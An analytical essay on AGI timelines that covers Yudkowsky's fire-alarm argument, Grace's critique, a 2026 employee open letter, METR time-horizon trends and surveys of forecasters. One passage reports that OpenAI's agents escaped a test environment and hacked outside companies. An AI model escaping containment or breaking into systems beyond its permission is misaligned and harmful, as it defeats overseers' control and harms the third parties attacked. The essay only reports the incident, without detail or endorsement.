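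Yudkowsky argued that a lack of visible signs does not guarantee that AGI is far off. This is compatible with the weak reading of the first-step fallacy, that early progress does not guarantee that AGI is near, and together the two claims leave the date very uncertain. He wrote, "I don't mean to say we know that AGI is imminent", and complained that most claims that AGI is near, like most claims that it is far, are not based on any model of progress. He thought confident predictions of timing are rarely possible more than a year or two ahead, which applies to a forecast of AGI in five years as much as to one of AGI in fifty.

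### Selected cases and false alarms

An obvious objection is that Yudkowsky picked his cases. He does not count the technologies that experts correctly called distant, though he admits there were some. Even good forecasters will be surprised occasionally. If a technology has a constant 2% chance of arriving each year, the average wait is fifty years, but the chance that it arrives within two is about 4%. Among 25 such technologies, about one would arrive within two years, as flight did after Wright's forecast.

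Yudkowsky can reply that a few cases are enough to show that experts may see nothing coming. Those cases support his mirror image of the weak reading, but they don't show that a lack of signs is no evidence at all, which would be the mirror image of the strong reading. As with the patient's clear scan, the strength of this evidence depends on whether signs would have appeared by now, and therefore on whether the leading groups publish what they know.

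Skeptics can also point out that the famous errors in AI were in the opposite direction, with Simon's 1957 predictions and many others coming too early. But until AGI exists, forecasts of its arrival can only be proven wrong by being too early. Smaller milestones are a fairer comparison, and forecasts of those have been both too early and too late, as with chess and the Winograd schemas.

### Whether alarms exist

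Katja Grace, who leads the research group AI Impacts, disputes the essay's account of how fire alarms work. Grace (2021) points out that people often ignore real alarms. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people sitting with actors stayed in the room even though an alarm was also ringing. She thinks alarms work mostly because they wake people who have not noticed the fire, or because a school or employer has ruled in advance that everyone must go outside.

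People also don't usually need an alarm before they act. Concern about the ozone layer began with a few researchers and grew until a 1976 report by the US National Academy of Sciences led to bans on the chemicals responsible. Biologists met at Asilomar to discuss the risks of recombinant DNA after a handful of them had worried about particular experiments, and some colleagues opposed them to the end. Grace accepts that fear of looking frightened slows this process, but she does not think it prevents action. She also thinks AI already has partial alarms, such as a survey in which the median machine-learning researcher gave a 5% chance of an outcome about as bad as the destruction of the world. A worried person can cite such a figure instead of relying on their own judgement.

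A commenter on the forum version of Grace's *Beyond fire alarms* objected that gradual concern had failed to prevent the Chernobyl and Challenger disasters or to contain COVID-19. These cases show that gradual concern can be too slow, as Grace had conceded, but not that people wait for one unmistakable signal. She advises people to keep weighing the evidence while allowing for the bias toward calm. Her most useful observation may be that people build fire alarms. If AI has none, this is partly because no institution has decided in advance what would set one off and what everyone should then do.

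### "Pacing the Frontier"

The best candidate for an alarm so far is the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, which employees of the leading AI companies published on 28 July 2026. It had 1,134 signers at launch (Stan, 2026) and 1,324 a few days later (Willison, 2026), including Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The signers warn that companies could be close to automating AI research and that AI may then improve faster than people can understand or control it. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace that work deliberately.

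John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination may be needed. That is close to what Yudkowsky says a fire alarm does. The signers also work where he thinks the best knowledge is, although they have a stake in how governments treat their companies. Yudkowsky predicted that prestigious heads of AI groups would still be dismissing fears of catastrophe when AGI was almost finished. If AGI is near now, the signers don't fit that prediction well.

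In other ways the letter falls short of an alarm. It gives no date for AGI, and the signers do not ask anyone to slow down yet. OpenAI's endorsement, reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, puts the possible need for pacing "at some point in the future". The press disagreed about what the letter requested. ABC7's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) presented it as a call to slow down, while *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) described a request for tools to use if a slowdown ever became necessary. Because people disagree about what the letter means, it has not created the common knowledge that an alarm would.

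The events around the letter fit Grace's account better. A week before it, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, usually a leading advocate of faster development, said afterwards that "we may have to pace" AI. His concern had grown in response to an incident that fell well short of a running AGI.

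A student who is the only one to leave a smoky room risks only embarrassment, and an alarm removes that risk. But a company that slows down alone may lose its lead to a rival, even if everyone agrees about the danger. Axios compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by continuing, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both stopped. Common knowledge of the danger does not change those incentives, but an enforceable agreement could.

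## How the argument changes AGI forecasts

Many AGI forecasts extend a trend. The forecaster measures how fast AI systems have improved at certain tasks, assumes that they will keep improving at about the same rate, and calculates when they will reach a level that counts as general intelligence. The last step depends on the continuum premise, that skill at the measured tasks and general intelligence lie on one line. If they do not, the trend can continue as predicted without ever reaching AGI, just as the man in the tree can climb at a steady speed without ever reaching the moon.

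### METR's time horizons

The trend that forecasters rely on most comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, called METR's measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method. METR times skilled people on each task, has AI systems attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve showing how a system's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The system's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Task length here means how long a skilled person takes, though the system itself may need only a few minutes.

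In March 2025 the longest time horizon was about an hour. By November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put it at up to 27 hours for public models on a new and harder set of tasks, doubling about every 3.6 months. A working month is about 167 hours, which is 6.2 times as long, or about 2.6 doublings. At that rate, AI systems should manage month-long tasks in nine to ten months, around September 2027.

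Errors in the 27-hour time horizon would shift the date less than one might expect. METR often estimates how long a task would take a person, and as of January 2026 it had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more (METR, 2026). In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the data to allow for this and found that the time horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. An error that large in the time horizon would shift the September date by only about four months. The date depends more on the doubling time. In METR's original figures, time horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, and at that rate month-long tasks are a year and a half away.

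The calculation does not show how a month-long task on METR's scale relates to AGI. The tasks are mostly software problems with checkable answers. METR also tried some tasks that require judgement, and the results were worse. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), AI systems designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful, and the systems were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

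This difference may arise because developers have improved AI systems' coding and mathematics through reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for successful attempts. This works well when a computer can check the answer immediately, but badly when the result takes months to judge, as with the choice of a research direction. The training method behind the trend may therefore work best on the tasks that are easiest to measure. However, Kinniment and colleagues found that AI systems are improving on hard-to-score tasks too, so this is not yet a barrier.

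The same multiple of task length can also be a larger or smaller step in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. It found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI, while beyond 30 minutes difficulty rose steadily with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

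Lewis (2026) makes a more general objection in *General capability*. Claims that AI is improving exponentially, or that it has hit a wall, require a scale on which each unit represents the same amount of improvement, just as each degree Celsius represents the same amount of warming. Lewis argues that no measure of AI capability has this property. Dreyfus doubted that narrow and general intelligence lie on one line, but Lewis's objection would hold even if they did, because nobody could say how far along it we are.

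### The case from ordinary work

The strongest current case against extrapolating METR's trend compares it with what AI systems do inside the companies that build them. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) draws on Google's figures and OpenAI's November report, *Research acceleration* (2026). He converts each system's score on an index of many benchmarks into the length of task that the system should complete 80% of the time. The resulting task lengths are 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. For the best systems of 1 September, the conversion gives 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's own estimate, so that estimate works out to about 12 minutes.

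The gap is smaller at a 50% success rate. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours. This suggests a time horizon of two or three hours, about a tenth of METR's figure. The agents also perform unevenly, succeeding at 79% of checks on training runs but failing 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running a trained model).

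Naam thinks benchmarks overstate AI's abilities because their designers need tasks that a computer can grade, which leaves out much of the messiness of real work. Dreyfus made a similar argument about STUDENT, but he had to base it on how the program worked, whereas Naam has measurements from the workplace.

A constant gap would only delay the forecast. If the time horizon for real work is a tenth of METR's and doubles just as fast, it is about a year behind, and even a 133-fold gap would mean a delay of only about two years. Naam's more damaging claim is that the gap is growing. OpenAI's internal time horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predict. If that continues, benchmark progress isn't carrying over to ordinary research, and adding a year or two won't be enough to correct the forecast.

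However, four months is a short period, and 80% is an awkward threshold for real work. If more than a fifth of the tasks that staff hand over are impossible or too vague to complete, no AI system can reach 80%. Naam discusses this objection and the possibility that Anthropic, which has published less, is far ahead of the other two. His figures are good evidence that the 27 hours do not apply to ordinary research, but weaker evidence that progress in such research is slow.

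### When a success is evidence

An example with invented numbers shows how much a success should change a forecast. The initial forecast gives a 20% chance that current methods lead to AGI and an 80% chance that a barrier blocks them. An AI system then succeeds at a difficult task. The chance of this success was 90% if there is no barrier. It was still 60% if there is one, because current methods can do most of what the task requires.

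The chance of no barrier and a success was 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, and the chance of a barrier and a success was 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. The success has happened, so the chance that current methods lead to AGI is now 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.48), or 27%. If a success had been only 10% likely with a barrier, 0.48 would become 0.08 and that chance would be 69%.

Suppose the chance of AGI within ten years is 80% if there is no barrier and 10% if there is one. The chance with a barrier is above zero because someone might find a new method that gets past it.

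| | Barrier makes success 60% likely | Barrier makes success 10% likely |
|---|---|---|
| **Current methods lead to AGI** | | |
| Before the attempt | 20% | 20% |
| After a success | 27% | 69% |
| After a failure | 6% | 3% |
| **AGI within ten years** | | |
| Before the attempt | 24% | 24% |
| After a success | 29% | 58% |
| After a failure | 14% | 12% |

The same success raises the ten-year forecast from 24% to either 29% or 58%, depending on what the barrier was supposed to prevent. Under the strong reading of the fallacy, a success is equally likely with or without a barrier, so the forecast stays at 24%. The weak reading is compatible with every number in the table.

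Skeptics therefore need to say in advance what the barrier prevents machines from doing. Otherwise they can too easily decide after each success that the task never needed common sense. Sometimes that is true, and Hofstadter said it about the Winograd schemas years before machines solved them. But if a critic only ever says it afterwards, the claim that there is a barrier is compatible with any result. People who expect AGI soon should likewise say which failures would change their minds.

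Small pieces of evidence can also add up. Three successes like the one in the left-hand column would raise the 20% to 46% if each were an independent test, but three high scores by similar systems on similar benchmarks are closer to a single test.

### How past predictions have done

Simon's 1957 prediction about chess came true thirty years late. His prediction about a theorem is harder to date. In 1996 a program by William McCune proved the Robbins conjecture, an open problem in algebra, but people can disagree about whether the theorem was important enough. The Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics until an AI-assisted proof in November 2026, is clearly important enough. But Simon predicted that the computer would discover its theorem as well as prove it, and Bernhard Riemann stated this one in 1859.

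Simon was therefore right that machines could do these things, but wrong by decades about when. In 1960, as Mitchell recounts, he also said that machines would be capable within twenty years "of doing any work that a man can do". They still are not. The chess victory came with no AGI in sight, so it is consistent with there being a barrier to AGI.

Mitchell's examples in 2021 were self-driving cars, housekeeping robots and conversational companions, which she said had turned out much harder than many people expected. She gave no dates, so later events can only show how long the difficulty lasted, not prove her wrong. The optimists she quotes gave dates and missed them. *The Guardian* predicted in 2015 that its readers would be permanent backseat drivers from 2020, and in 2019 Elon Musk promised more than a million fully self-driving cars within a year.

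Driverless taxis now work in several cities. Waymo, the largest American operator, gives more than half a million rides a week, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). The company compared more than 270 million driverless miles with human driving and found 82% fewer injury-causing crashes. But on 11 November 2026 California barred its cars from freeways, after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. A car that lacked common sense would behave this way, handling ordinary traffic better than people do but misreading an unusual situation that almost any driver would understand.

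Robots have further to go. In Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a humanoid robot picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had general-purpose language models control a simulated humanoid in ten tasks, and the best model succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. Neither result shows that a robot could keep house, because a production line is far more orderly than a kitchen and mistakes in a simulation don't damage real objects.

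Conversational companions are now available as products. Gallup surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries and found that 33% had used AI as a companion, as 404 Media reported in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026). Mitchell could still deny that the chatbots understand what they are told, but people evidently talk to them without needing to settle that question.

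The Remote Labor Index comes closer to the definition of AGI than any of these. It tests AI agents on real freelance projects that clients have paid for, and measures how often reviewers judge the result at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent managed 2.5%. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for its Claude Fable 5.2 model. Lewis's warning applies, since a score more than sixteen times as high does not make an agent sixteen times as capable. The agent also still falls short on nearly three projects in five. But anyone who said in October 2025 that a barrier would keep agents from doing varied paid work should now be much less confident in that view.

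LeCun did commit himself in advance. In June 2023 he told The Hub, "My bet is that within five years, those autoregressive LLMs will disappear", which gives the bet a deadline of June 2028. An autoregressive large language model writes text piece by piece, predicting each piece from what came before. LeCun expected more controllable systems to replace these models, and thought the new systems might be able to reason and plan, which he said the models of 2023 could not do.

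LeCun's prediction that autoregressive language models will disappear is going badly so far. Language models are still at the centre of the leading AI systems, and developers have added reasoning by training them further rather than by replacing them. He could still be right if a different design takes over in the next year and a half. It is less clear whether he would be right if the successor keeps an autoregressive model as one part among several, because he did not say what would count as disappearing. If he is wrong, that would show that at least some of what he thought was missing did not require a new kind of system, but not that making the models larger is enough to reach AGI.

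Forecasts based on trends can also be checked against results. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, extended the trend and predicted a time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. In March, after a new model reached about 12 hours, she called her forecasts much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). The November figure was 27 hours. METR had changed the tasks by then, so the comparison is rough, but her first forecast looks better than her correction. The 12-hour estimate that prompted the correction was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

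### What researchers and forecasters expect

In 2025 a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. Of these, 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. This supports Mitchell and LeCun's view that a barrier exists, but it is not a forecast of when AGI will arrive. A respondent could think that scaling will fail and still expect somebody to find the missing idea next year. The survey also predates most of the results of 2026.

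In surveys that do ask for dates, the answers have changed a lot. Mitchell cites surveys from 2016 and 2018 in which the median researcher gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by some date between 2040 and 2060. In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 researchers when machines would outperform people at every task, and the 50% date was 2047, thirteen years earlier than in their survey of the year before. The 50% date for the automation of all occupations was 2116, so there was still a gap between the answers to the two questions, as Yudkowsky had pointed out in the 2017 survey.

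Some specialist forecasters expect a decisive step much sooner. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. By this they mean roughly the point when an AI company would do better with only automated researchers than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. As recently as August, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had the shortest timeline in the group, gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

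They changed their minds because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as it had historically, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times as fast, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues infer that AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. If better AI speeds up the research that produces the next AI, the doubling time itself should shrink, and the calculation that gave September 2027 would put the date too late. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check METR's estimate.

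OpenAI's target is a little later: it aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It gave that date in *Research acceleration* (2026), a September report with the same main title as the one Naam uses. The company also announced that it had an automated "research intern", which carries out well-defined tasks under human direction. It added that "People still set our research priorities" and decide which results to pursue. METR found AI systems weakest at that kind of judgement. Anyone who forecasts full automation in 2027 or 2028 is therefore assuming that skill at running experiments will soon bring skill at choosing them, which is the continuum premise applied to a single profession.
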